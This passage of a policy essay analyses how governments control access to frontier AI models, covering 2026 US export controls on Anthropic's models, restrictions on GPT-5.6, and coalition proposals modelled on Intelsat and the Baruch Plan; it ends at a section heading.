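Two weeks later Lutnick partly relented. His letter of 26 June allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to more than 100 American institutions listed in an annex, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Fable 5, the weaker and safer version, remained blocked. Semafor reported that Lutnick had decided "appropriate safeguards" were in place for the trusted partners named in the annex. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that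 the department had assessed "diversion risks", the danger that a controlled product reaches someone other than the approved user.

During this period the government could veto individual users, and it had a legal instrument to back its vetoes. Anthropic still had to agree to supply an institution, but its agreement was no longer enough.

On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or the company failed to meet its commitments.

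Anthropic's published commitments go further than the executive order requires of anyone. The company promised to give designated officials early access to any model that advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with its safeguards, and to assign technical staff to help them test both. It also promised computing power for government research and advance copies of its reports on threats.

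After 30 June Anthropic no longer needed a licence for any customer, but it said it was still coordinating with the government on extending Mythos 5 to the other Glasswing partners, both American and foreign. Lutnick could restore the licence requirement with another letter, so it was prudent to ask first.

### GPT-5.6 and the power of a request

OpenAI received the same demand, worded more politely. On 25 June, an unnamed source told Axios that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, had asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

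OpenAI complied the next day. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quotes OpenAI's announcement, which confirmed that the government had requested the limited start. But OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, which is different from asking for approval, because approval would let officials remove partners from the list. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

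No published order required any of this, so OpenAI could apparently have refused. The Center for American Progress argues that the controls on Anthropic served as an implicit threat to every other developer, which is plausible because they were still in force when OpenAI agreed. However, Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic shut its models down, and that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI may have been willing to cooperate anyway, and may also have noticed what happened to Anthropic when it fell out with the Commerce Department.

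Altman told his staff that this was not OpenAI's preferred long-term arrangement, according to The Information. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, sided with him and warned that the administration was departing from its own strategy for winning the AI race. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that the dispute was public and divided people who had recently agreed that the government should leave AI alone.

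### Gold Eagle and the trusted-partner list

On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. In *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), the law firm K&L Gates traces it to section 2(d) of the June order and names the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of War as the agencies that run it, in voluntary collaboration with industry. According to the White House's launch announcement (2026), Gold Eagle takes in reports of vulnerabilities, ranks them and coordinates scans to verify them. When a frontier model finds thousands of flaws at once, somebody has to decide which to repair first, and this seems a sensible job for a government.

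CNBC then gave a different account of Gold Eagle, reporting that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Citing two people familiar with the matter, it said the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak would also need explicit government approval. One source said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of these approvals. A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. Both accounts appear in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

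The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. The official could be right about the approval of releases while CNBC's sources are right about the approval of partner lists. A company can also volunteer for an arrangement that then requires it to get consent. The Next Web treats government control as established fact, but that conclusion still depends largely on unnamed sources.

The legal basis for such a role would be weak. Section 2(d) covers finding vulnerabilities and distributing repairs, but does not mention choosing who may use a model. Partner selection comes under section 3, which makes it joint and voluntary. If Gold Eagle does hold a veto over the lists, it is because developers have agreed to ask for its approval or because they fear another export-control letter.

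### The unpublished framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework with developers, and they finished it in early August. On 4 August the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to discuss it. The attending companies agreed to the framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), but the administration decided not to publish it. The public does not know which models it covers, where the thresholds lie or which organisations count as trusted partners.

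Companies that were not invited did not know either. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) noted that the administration had still not released the framework as of 13 October, and asked whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments at all.

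*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework exempts lower-cost "open" models, those with published weights. A strict supporter of government approval might think open models need review more than closed ones, since nobody can recall them once their weights are published. But officials may reasonably think that cheaper models are less dangerous, and may doubt that reviewing American open models would achieve much while Chinese developers publish theirs.

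The framework's text is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it gives the government a veto, a vote or only an early look. The June order is the best guide, and its provisions give officials no licensing power. But the order does not prevent a developer from promising, in an agreement with the government, to wait for consent.

### Secret criteria, favourites and no appeal

The NSA has good reason to keep the test questions in its cyber benchmark secret. If it published the benchmark, developers could train their models to score just below the threshold, and attackers would learn which abilities the agency fears most. But this doesn't justify hiding who makes the decision, how long it may take or what a refused company can do next, because none of that information would help an attacker.

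Members of Congress had trouble finding out even these things. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), published by Representative Sam Liccardo's office, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. They asked whether Anthropic had been given the facts and a chance to fix the problem, whether Commerce had tested rival models against the same standard, what the criteria for restoring access were, and who in the administration would decide. Other developers would have needed the same answers to avoid similar restrictions.

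Secret criteria also make favouritism hard to detect. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that joint selection of partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, as Tom's Hardware reported. The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples. In one, officials name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. In the other, a president holds back one company's model while approving that of a competitor in which his family has invested. Under the present arrangements, outsiders might never learn of such decisions.

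It is uncertain whether Anthropic was a victim of favouritism. The Pentagon had blacklisted it months earlier, and Just Security found no clear reason why Commerce had singled out its models. But officials also restricted GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI was not in dispute with the government. The Center for American Progress, though hostile to the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The treatment was unequal mainly in its form, since officials made a request to OpenAI but threatened Anthropic with prosecution.

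A developer that believes officials have treated it unfairly has little legal recourse. The 2018 act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual procedure for challenging federal agencies in court. A company can still argue that an official exceeded the act or violated the constitution, but judges tend to defer to the government on national security, and a company preparing to go public may not want a lawsuit. Anthropic negotiated instead, with its staff meeting officials almost every day. Its models were available again after 18 days, probably sooner than a court would have ruled.

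An organisation that wanted to use the model, such as the hospital network, is in a worse position. It would not receive the letter or take part in the negotiations, and it might not know that anyone had considered its case. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the question of access as moving quietly out of open politics.

### Why export law fits badly

Congress wrote export law for things that cross borders, such as machines, software and technical documents. With a hosted model, only requests and answers cross the border, and Reddie asks what counts as an export in that case. Export-control specialists told Reuters that the regulations do not control remote access, which raises doubts about whether the Commerce Department had the authority to restrict it. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) likewise describes an expansion of controls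 from transfers of technology to mere use.

The government could answer that using a model resembles a transfer of technical knowledge, since a foreign engineer who asks Mythos 5 how to exploit a flaw may learn as much as one who reads a controlled document. This argument has some force for a model's most dangerous answers, but the June letter covered every use, including tasks such as help with a spreadsheet, where the argument is very weak.

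The House members also pointed out that the 2018 act requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the Commerce Department identifies an emerging technology for control. They asked whether the department had met these requirements and, if not, on what basis it could skip them. A private letter that takes effect immediately is hard to reconcile with public notice, though the department may claim a separate power to act on urgent risks.

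Even if the controls were lawful, they relied on nationality, which is a poor measure of danger. The rule as written would have required a licence for a Canadian engineer working on safeguards at Anthropic, but not for an American criminal. Proper screening would consider who the user is, what they want to do and what protections are in place. The 26 June annex came closer to this by approving named institutions together with their foreign staff.

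### Rules, deadlines and the bills in Congress

Most of the critics want the government to keep the power but put it in writing. Anthropic asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Just Security called on the Commerce Department to publish guidance on the nature of the threat and the steps that would remove it, but said the department might be limited to one-off private directives unless the government considered broader safety rules.

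The Center for American Progress offers the fullest list of remedies. Under its proposal, Congress would give the executive branch a clear power to restrict a model temporarily. Officials would have to disclose each restriction, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to override it. These protections would apply whichever law officials used, so officials could not avoid them by going back to export controls.

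A deadline would probably be a more effective check than judicial review in a case like that of June 2026. A court can examine classified evidence in private, but a restriction that lasts 18 days may end before the first hearing. Lutnick's controls applied "until further notice". If a statute had made them lapse after 30 days unless he published reasons and renewed them, nobody would have needed to sue to make him justify keeping them.

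Congress would find it hard to override a president who wanted to keep a model restricted. Under the American constitution, a resolution with legal force must pass both houses and go to the president, who can veto it. Congress would then need two-thirds of each house to lift the restriction. It would help if long restrictions expired unless Congress voted to continue them, but a divided Congress might then let a justified restriction lapse.

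Two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, address parts of the problem. In August 2026, the Center for American Progress described both as recently introduced and as early attempts that Congress would have to build on. Neither bill creates any powers or protections unless it becomes law.

None of these remedies deals easily with informal requests. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to, there was no order for a judge to review or Congress to override. A statute could require officials to record every request to restrict a model and publish it after a short delay. Otherwise, stricter rules for formal orders may encourage officials to make informal requests instead.

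### Several governments, several vetoes

The European Union has put its version of this power in a published law, the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 93 it may request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can contest the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

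This differs from the American practice. A developer does not need the Commission's permission to launch, so the power is closer to stop power than to a licence. The duties are public, and the developer knows which institution will decide and where to appeal. However, the Commission is unlikely to act as fast as Washington, which sent a developer a letter at 5:21 on a Friday and required it to comply that evening.

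China may become a third gatekeeper. It reportedly plans its own export limits but has not yet published rules. It could impose them through its existing list of technologies that need permission for export. In 2020 the Chinese government added several AI techniques to that list, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok's recommendation algorithm.

These powers combine even though no joint body exists. Suppose the hospital network is in Spain and the model belongs to an American developer. The developer must agree to supply it, the US government must not forbid its export, and the European Commission must not restrict it in Europe. If the hospitals' security tool also relies on a Chinese model, the Chinese government could interrupt the tool too. Any one of these parties can cut the hospitals off, and the others cannot restore the access it withdraws. The effect is much like a unanimity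 rule, although nobody has adopted one and the parties never meet to discuss the case.

The demands can also contradict one another. The AI Act lets the Commission request access to a model to evaluate it. Conner asks whether the secret American framework forbids developers to share covered models with foreign governments. If it does, a developer could not obey both. It might have to withdraw the model from Europe, and European hospitals would lose it even though neither government had decided that they should.

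Vetoes by multiple governments work best on hosted models from large companies with customers around the world, because those companies need many governments' goodwill. They do much less to restrict a model whose weights are already public. In the week of Gold Eagle's launch, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or exceeded Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, according to The Next Web. Sacks called this "concerning" and warned that the rest of the world would not follow American rules. Both a hospital waiting for several governments' approval and the criminals attacking it could use such a model instead.

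## The view that a coalition of states should hold control together

Several governments can each cut off a model that a company hosts without consulting the others. No coalition of states yet holds this control jointly, but supporters of one would replace the separate vetoes with joint decisions by a small group of allied states, under a rule agreed in advance. They also want the allies to build the most capable models together, or at least to take part in the project that builds them, because whoever owns a model decides who may use it.

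The proposals are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do. The questions about votes and vetoes would be much the same for today's restricted models, such as Mythos.

### Allies as a check on the leading state

A government that alone controlled the most capable AI could use it to stay in power at home or to dominate other countries. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, argues in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) that sharing control with allies would make this harder, because each country would fear losing power to the others and so would insist on safeguards before joining. He adds that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want that than one leader picked at random.

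To illustrate how strong this second argument could be, suppose each of nine leaders independently has a one-in-ten chance of having such ambitions. The chance that at least five of them do is then less than one in a thousand. But the ambitions of allied democracies' leaders are not independent, since similar political movements often rise in several countries at once. The argument also assumes that the median leader decides, whereas under MacAskill's plan the US government would decide most things.

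Allies also have resources that the United States needs. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, lists chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands, chips from Taiwan, researchers in Britain and Canada, and cheap electricity in Canada, France and Scandinavia. He also expected the largest computing clusters to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by about 2030, which several governments could fund more easily than one. If the allies pooled these resources in one project, they would have a clear lead over any rival and could spend longer on testing.

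The third attraction is legitimacy, because several elected governments have a broader mandate than one, though still only from their own voters. Belfield thinks rivals would also fear a joint project less, because it would be very hard for a president to secretly persuade allies and companies to join a surprise attack.

A world body would have an even broader mandate, but MacAskill expects a small group of democracies to be easier to set up and less prone to deadlock. His main evidence comes from satellites.

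### How Intelsat shared control of satellites

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, built and ran the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Rose Hadshar, traces its origins to 1962, when the US Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a global system with other nations. The United States had the technology to build the satellites alone, but it needed other countries to allow ground stations on their land. It also wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, which imposing a system on other countries would have spoiled.

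In August 1964 the United States, a group of European states, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. COMSAT managed the system, and a committee of the members governed it. Votes followed each country's expected use of the satellites, which the negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1 per cent, partly because long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, also counted. Countries that joined later could have at most 17 per cent between them, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion to make room. Forethought gives the guaranteed American minimum as 50.5 per cent. (The figures don't quite fit together, since taking 17 per cent off 60.1 leaves 49.9.)

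The United States could therefore always block a decision, and it could pass routine ones alone. But for fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed another 12.5 percentage points of the vote from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan together held only 8.5, so it needed at least some European votes. For some of these decisions, including those on budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5 points if the members had not agreed after 60 days. The Europeans could then delay a launch but could not block it permanently if Canada, Australia and Japan all voted with the United States.

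In practice the members made most decisions unanimously. The voting record alone doesn't show whether this was because the rules pushed Washington to bargain until everyone was satisfied or because the allies saw little point in voting against a majority holder.

The allies accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. Talks on a permanent arrangement began in 1969, and the resulting agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent and took the management away from COMSAT. The United States had expected to lose influence and accepted this in exchange for control of the early decisions, especially the choice of satellite.

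Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant state will sometimes accept weighted voting with limits on its own power. It is weaker evidence about access to AI, because its members wanted as many countries as possible to use the satellites, whereas a coalition that controlled a model like Mythos would often have to turn applicants away. Intelsat's members also had free access to its inventions and technical data, but giving every member of an AI coalition a usable copy of a model's weights would make it nearly impossible to control access. One reply, from the online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, is that founders could hold encrypted pieces of the weights and the project could demand strong security from its contractors.

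### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill's plan, "Intelsat for AGI", adapts these rules, with nine countries as founders. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of advanced chips.

The founders would pay companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI to develop the models, but the project would own the results. A developer can now refuse any customer, but as a contractor it would lose that power. Member countries would also promise not to train a model with more than 10^27 computing operations unless the project approved, so they could not easily build a rival model.

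MacAskill divides the ownership as follows:

- 52 per cent for the United States
- 15 per cent for the other eight founders together
- 10 per cent for all countries "in good standing", half of it in equal shares and half by population
- 23 per cent for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals

A country outside the project is in good standing if it has not tried to train frontier models without permission and has not attacked a member. Countries in good standing would receive cheap but restricted access to models, a share of the profits and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The others would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

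Voting power depends on ownership, but only countries may vote. Most decisions need a simple majority. Major decisions include deploying a model, releasing its weights and setting the basic aims that developers train into it. These need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

### Who can pass a decision and who can block it

MacAskill doesn't work out in detail who could pass or block what, so these calculations are not his. Suppose first that other countries buy the whole 23 per cent and that every share carries a vote. The United States then has 52 per cent of the votes, enough to carry any ordinary decision alone. To pass a major decision, it needs another 14.7 per cent and the support of at least five other founders. Nobody can pass a major decision without the United States, because the others together have only 48 per cent. Any four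 of the other founders can also block a major decision, however few votes they hold, because that would leave only five founders in favour and six are required.

On votes alone, MacAskill's rule is very close to Intelsat's. In 1964 the United States needed 12.5 of the 39.9 points it did not already hold, and under MacAskill's rule it would need 14.7 of 48, about 31 per cent in both cases. The main addition is the count of founders, which protects small allies much better than their votes do, because the eight hold less than 2 per cent each on average.

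Companies that buy the 23 per cent get no votes, and MacAskill doesn't specify whether their shares still count towards the total. If they don't, the United States has 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, and reaches two-thirds by itself. The same would be true at the start, before anyone had bought these shares, and would remain true until other countries had bought more than one percentage point.

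It is also uncertain whether the 10 per cent for countries in good standing carries votes. The draft treaty that MacAskill appends to his note gives only members influence over decisions, while non-members receive profits and other advantages. If their shares carry no votes either, the American share of the vote rises again.

| Shares that carry votes | Total votes | US share | Does the US have two-thirds alone? |
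|---|---|---|---|
| All shares | 100 | 52.0% | No, it needs 14.7 more points |
| All except the 23%, sold to companies | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Only the founders' shares | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

In the last two cases, only the requirement for six founders restrains the United States, but the draft treaty omits that requirement and sets only a threshold of two-thirds of the vote share for major decisions. Under that text, the United States could decide alone to deploy a model, publish its weights or cut a country off from AI trade. It could also amend the treaty alone, since an amendment is a major decision.

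MacAskill probably meant the stricter rule, because one of his main aims is to prevent any one country from controlling superintelligence. He also warns that many of his details are surely wrong. But the allies would sign the treaty, so they would need its text to include the founder count and state clearly which shares make up the total.

They would also need to know which decisions about access count as major. The draft treaty's list includes when to deploy a model, but not which customers may use it. If choosing customers is an ordinary decision, the United States could refuse the Spanish hospital network's request to use the project's cyber-defence model, even if all eight other founders wanted to supply it. The main proposal refers more broadly to "deployment decisions", which might cover the hospitals' request. Spain as a whole would be better protected against losing access than any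 one Spanish hospital, because declaring a country out of good standing is a major decision.

### Switches and keys

The plan also includes physical controls, which are not divided in proportion to votes. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If that access lets any one leader use a switch alone, New Zealand could halt a model that the other eight founders wanted to keep running, even though its vote would not affect an ordinary decision.

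Decrypting the weights would have a different threshold. Each founder would hold a part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt them. The United States has no special place in this count, so six other founders could unlock a model against Washington's wishes if they had the encrypted file and somewhere to run it, even though Washington could veto the release in a vote. Any four founders could also keep a model locked after losing an ordinary vote, whether or not the agreement allowed it.

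| Action | Who must agree | Can it happen without the US? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision | A majority of the votes | No |
| Major decision, main proposal | Two-thirds of the votes and six founders | No |
| Major decision, draft treaty | Two-thirds of the votes | No |
| Shutting down data centres | Apparently any one founder | Yes |
| Decrypting the weights | Six founders | Yes |

It makes some sense for stopping to be easier than starting when a mistake could be catastrophic. But if nine governments each have access to the switch, any of them could use it for blackmail in an unrelated dispute. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept this. In a footnote to a second version of his note, *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026), he suggests a milder arrangement in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. New Zealand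 could then reduce the project's capacity a little but could not shut it down.

### A partnership without votes

Belfield proposes a looser arrangement, a US-led public-private partnership with allied governments and the leading AI and chip companies, modelled on the programme that developed the F-35 fighter. Allied countries helped pay for the aircraft and joined at one of three levels, which determined how much technology they received, which contracts they could bid for and how early they got the aircraft.

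He considers several voting systems and expects the United States to reject all of them. Unanimity could cause deadlock, and the United States could be outvoted if each country had one vote. He thinks the US government would more likely make the decisions and notify or consult its allies. The allies would have no formal votes, only what he calls "voice" and "exit". They could negotiate terms before joining, raise objections later, and take their money and resources elsewhere if the US government ignored them.

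Consulted allies are not controllers by the definitions used so far. Their power to leave could still affect a decision if they supplied something the project could not easily replace. The Netherlands might be listened to because of its chipmaking machines, while an ally that had contributed only money would have less leverage, especially once the project had spent the money.

How users reach the model may matter more than these consultations. Belfield describes two routes:

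1. The partnership keeps the weights and lets users in member countries send requests to its own servers.
2. The partnership transfers the weights securely to a licensed company or public agency in each member country, which adapts the model and serves local users.

If a member's hospitals used the model through American servers, the US government could cut them off by closing their accounts. If they used it through a licensee in their own country, their own government could usually keep the licensee running during a quarrel with Washington. An ally with a domestic licensee but no vote would therefore have more practical control over access than a voting member of MacAskill's project whose citizens relied on American servers.

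Under the second route, every licensee is another place where someone could steal the weights or strip out the safeguards. Belfield compares the arrangement to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations, and he would have an international agency monitor the licensees. Weights are harder to account for than uranium, because a licensee that copies them still has the original, while a power station that diverts uranium has less left.

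### Influence through shares

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes leaving development with companies and letting people and governments all over the world buy shares in them. He regards this as an improved version of the present system. One company or several could build AGI. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate the company but promise not to nationalise it, tax it punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell.

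Influence would depend on shareholding, though some shares could carry more votes than others. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the first class. The other two might be reserved for citizens of countries that had accepted a framework for responsible AI, with the most powerful shares going to key parties at the founding. He stresses that the numbers are only illustrations, but the choice of numbers would greatly affect who held control. If 1 per cent of shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, the holders of that 1 per cent would have 91 per cent of the votes.

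A rival such as China could also invest, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any single country. It would share in the profits and have some say, so it might feel less need to race or sabotage the project. Bostrom admits that this is not enough at present to make America's rivals abandon their own efforts.

For access, the main difference from a coalition is that the company, rather than its shareholders, normally chooses the customers. The host government can forbid a sale. Bostrom calls this a dual veto and sees it as a safeguard, since a risky product would need the consent of both the company and the government. But both veto holders would probably be American. A foreign pension fund with shares in Anthropic could have done nothing about the export controls of June 2026, and Bostrom's model would permit the same controls again. Other governments could regulate the product at home, lobby Washington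 or, as a last resort, seize data centres on their own territory.

He also suggests a technical check that is less drastic than MacAskill's switches. Each country in a group would regularly send signed messages to the data centres, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. For example, with nine countries and a minimum of four messages, the project would stop only if at least six countries withheld theirs.

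Bostrom defends his model as fairer than a purely American project, which would exclude about 96 per cent of the world's population. He compares the two by the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96, while worldwide ownership of shares scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. The improvement is slight, and the comparison is with a national project rather than a coalition. A coalition that set aside shares for poorer countries by population might be more equal than either.

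### Why Washington would agree

Lutnick needed only a letter, and no ally's consent, to restrict Anthropic's models. A president with that power would need something substantial in return for sharing it. MacAskill suggests that the United States would gain money, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips, and keep control of most decisions. Allies could also apply pressure by withholding chipmaking equipment, closing their markets to American AI or starting a rival project.

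Belfield takes the threat of a rival project seriously but doubts that it is fully credible. Allies could combine European and East Asian chipmaking with British and Canadian researchers. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for their defence, and he doubts that they or the Europeans could replace its protection. Using his own judgement, he ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities, placing the allied project first on five, including legitimacy and safety, and last on feasibility.

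MacAskill thinks an agreement would be more likely if American leaders expected AI to start improving itself explosively, because both the gains from cooperation and the threats from other countries would be larger. But he thinks they are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet. In that case, sharing costs would be one of the better arguments for joining, though not a very strong one while companies can raise the money themselves. Bostrom observed in 2025 that private investors had so far supplied enough money, and he expects AI companies to prefer running their own projects to doing contract work for governments.

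The bargain looks even harder after the events of June 2026. Lutnick's first directive made no exception even for the other Five Eyes countries. This gives allied governments a stronger reason to want a formal say, but it also shows that the US government sees little need to give them one.

MacAskill still tentatively favours an international project, but he writes in a footnote to *My favourite version of an international AGI project* that he has become more hesitant. He now thinks it more likely that self-improvement will be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve the main safety problems. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought's collection of this research, states that the organisation does not plan to continue most of the work.

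### Whether it could act in time

Intelsat took two years to get from the American law to signed interim agreements, which is fast for a treaty organisation. Forethought credits this to American urgency, a small number of negotiators and the decision to postpone the hardest disputes. The Europeans also had little bargaining power, since they could not build a rival system. The allies have more of what the United States needs for AI, and Forethought concedes that they may hold out longer for better terms.

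The promise to renegotiate might also be worth less this time. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the allies could expect to bargain from a stronger position later. A country's lead in AGI might grow instead. MacAskill's draft treaty calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI arriving, or in 2045 if that is sooner. By then the United States might see no reason to accept anything like the 40 per cent cap.

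A working coalition would also have to decide quickly. Officials imposed and lifted the controls on Anthropic's models within 18 days, and nine governments might take longer than that to reach a decision. The F-35 programme, also multinational, became notorious for delays and extra costs. MacAskill would give the allies influence over only a few decisions and let the United States handle the rest. This would keep the project moving, but the allies would probably lose their say in urgent decisions about access. Bostrom would avoid the problem by starting with existing companies and adding treaties later, if governments can agree on them.

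### If the United States breaks the agreement

Something similar happened to the allies with atomic energy. In 1943 and 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that Britain and the United States would continue full cooperation on it after the war, for military and commercial purposes. In 1946, after the joint project had succeeded, Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from the technology, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense.

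Bostrom cites this case against both the Intelsat model and a joint laboratory. A formal treaty would bind the United States more firmly than those wartime agreements, but Congress can override a treaty with a later law, and the other countries would then have no remedy in American courts. He thinks property rights are safer because the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue for it.

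One of his own examples shows that this protection may be worth little to someone who wants control. In 1868 a treaty guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux, but the US military seized the land in 1876 and 1877 after prospectors found gold there. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $100 million, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land. An ally that lost access to a frontier model might similarly recover the value of its shares eventually, but its hospitals would need the model in the meantime.

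MacAskill relies on switches, encryption and data centres abroad to reduce the gains from a breach. These would help most if they prevented the United States from running the best model alone, and least if American officials had already made an unencrypted copy. Belfield's version offers less protection, because he would put the computing clusters in the United States under American security. The allies' best safeguard would be the weights their own licensees already held, but they would have weights only for the models Washington had agreed to share before the breach.

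### The countries left outside

All three authors must decide how to treat China. Belfield would exclude it because he considers the risk of espionage too high, and he would keep its developers behind by restricting their supply of chips. MacAskill assumes that the United States would not accept China as a founder, but he would encourage it to join later. To make that easier, he also leaves Taiwan out of the founders, even though its factories are among the hardest parts of the chip supply to replace. Taiwan could invest later under the name Chinese Taipei.

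MacAskill acknowledges that his group of nine is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only kind of shared control that Washington would accept. Even if he is right, the excluded countries may not accept it. China would have to give up training frontier models to be in good standing. In return, a project in which the United States held most of the votes would offer it restricted access, a small share of the profits and promises about its sovereignty. China already has its own developers, so it has good reason to refuse.

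The Soviet Union responded to Intelsat with its own satellite system, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik remained small, and Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. A coalition for AI would need a much larger lead to have the same success, because if even one comparable model existed outside the coalition, anyone refused access could use that model instead.

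## The view that control should be worldwide

Supporters of worldwide control want it to cover every country that could supply a frontier model, because AI crosses borders easily. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argue in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that a country's own regulation may not protect it, because its people can use foreign AI products and be harmed by AI accidents and misuse abroad.

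A partial agreement also gives outsiders time to catch up. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if only the United States stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but everyone else continued, another developer might catch up in a couple of years.

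The other complaint is about representation. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) point out in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that developing countries struggle to control global technology companies on their own, yet are likely to suffer some of the worst damage from dangerous AI. A coalition of nine rich countries would do little to solve this problem. But a worldwide agreement can bind every country without giving every country a vote, and the proposals differ a good deal on this point.

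### The Baruch Plan

The closest precedent is a plan for atomic energy. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, asked the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission to support an International Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would have owned or managed every atomic activity that could threaten world security, including the plants that made material for bombs. It would also have controlled the world's uranium and thorium. Countries could have done less dangerous work if the Authority licensed and inspected it. Once the system was working, the United States would have stopped making bombs and disposed of those it had.

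Baruch also wanted to make sure violators were punished. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could veto a punishment, even one aimed at itself, so he proposed that no country could use its veto to protect a violator of the atomic agreement. The veto would remain for other matters.

The United States had more friends in the UN, so the Soviet government expected to lose most votes and saw the veto as its main protection. Baruch's plan would also have required it to admit inspectors and give up control of part of its industry while the Americans still had the only bombs. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and the veto would stay. Stalin was secretly building his own bomb, so perhaps no version of the plan would have satisfied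 him.

At the end of December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan also needed the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had its veto, and it never took effect. Baruch could not remove the veto without the consent of the Soviet Union, which relied on it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

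Dean Acheson, whose committee had prepared an earlier version, thought the language on punishment added nothing and would make Soviet agreement almost impossible. His committee had relied on warning instead. If a country seized the Authority's plants, the others would know at once and have time to respond. Relying on warning seems better, since punishing a great power could mean war under any voting rule.

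### MAGIC and a single laboratory

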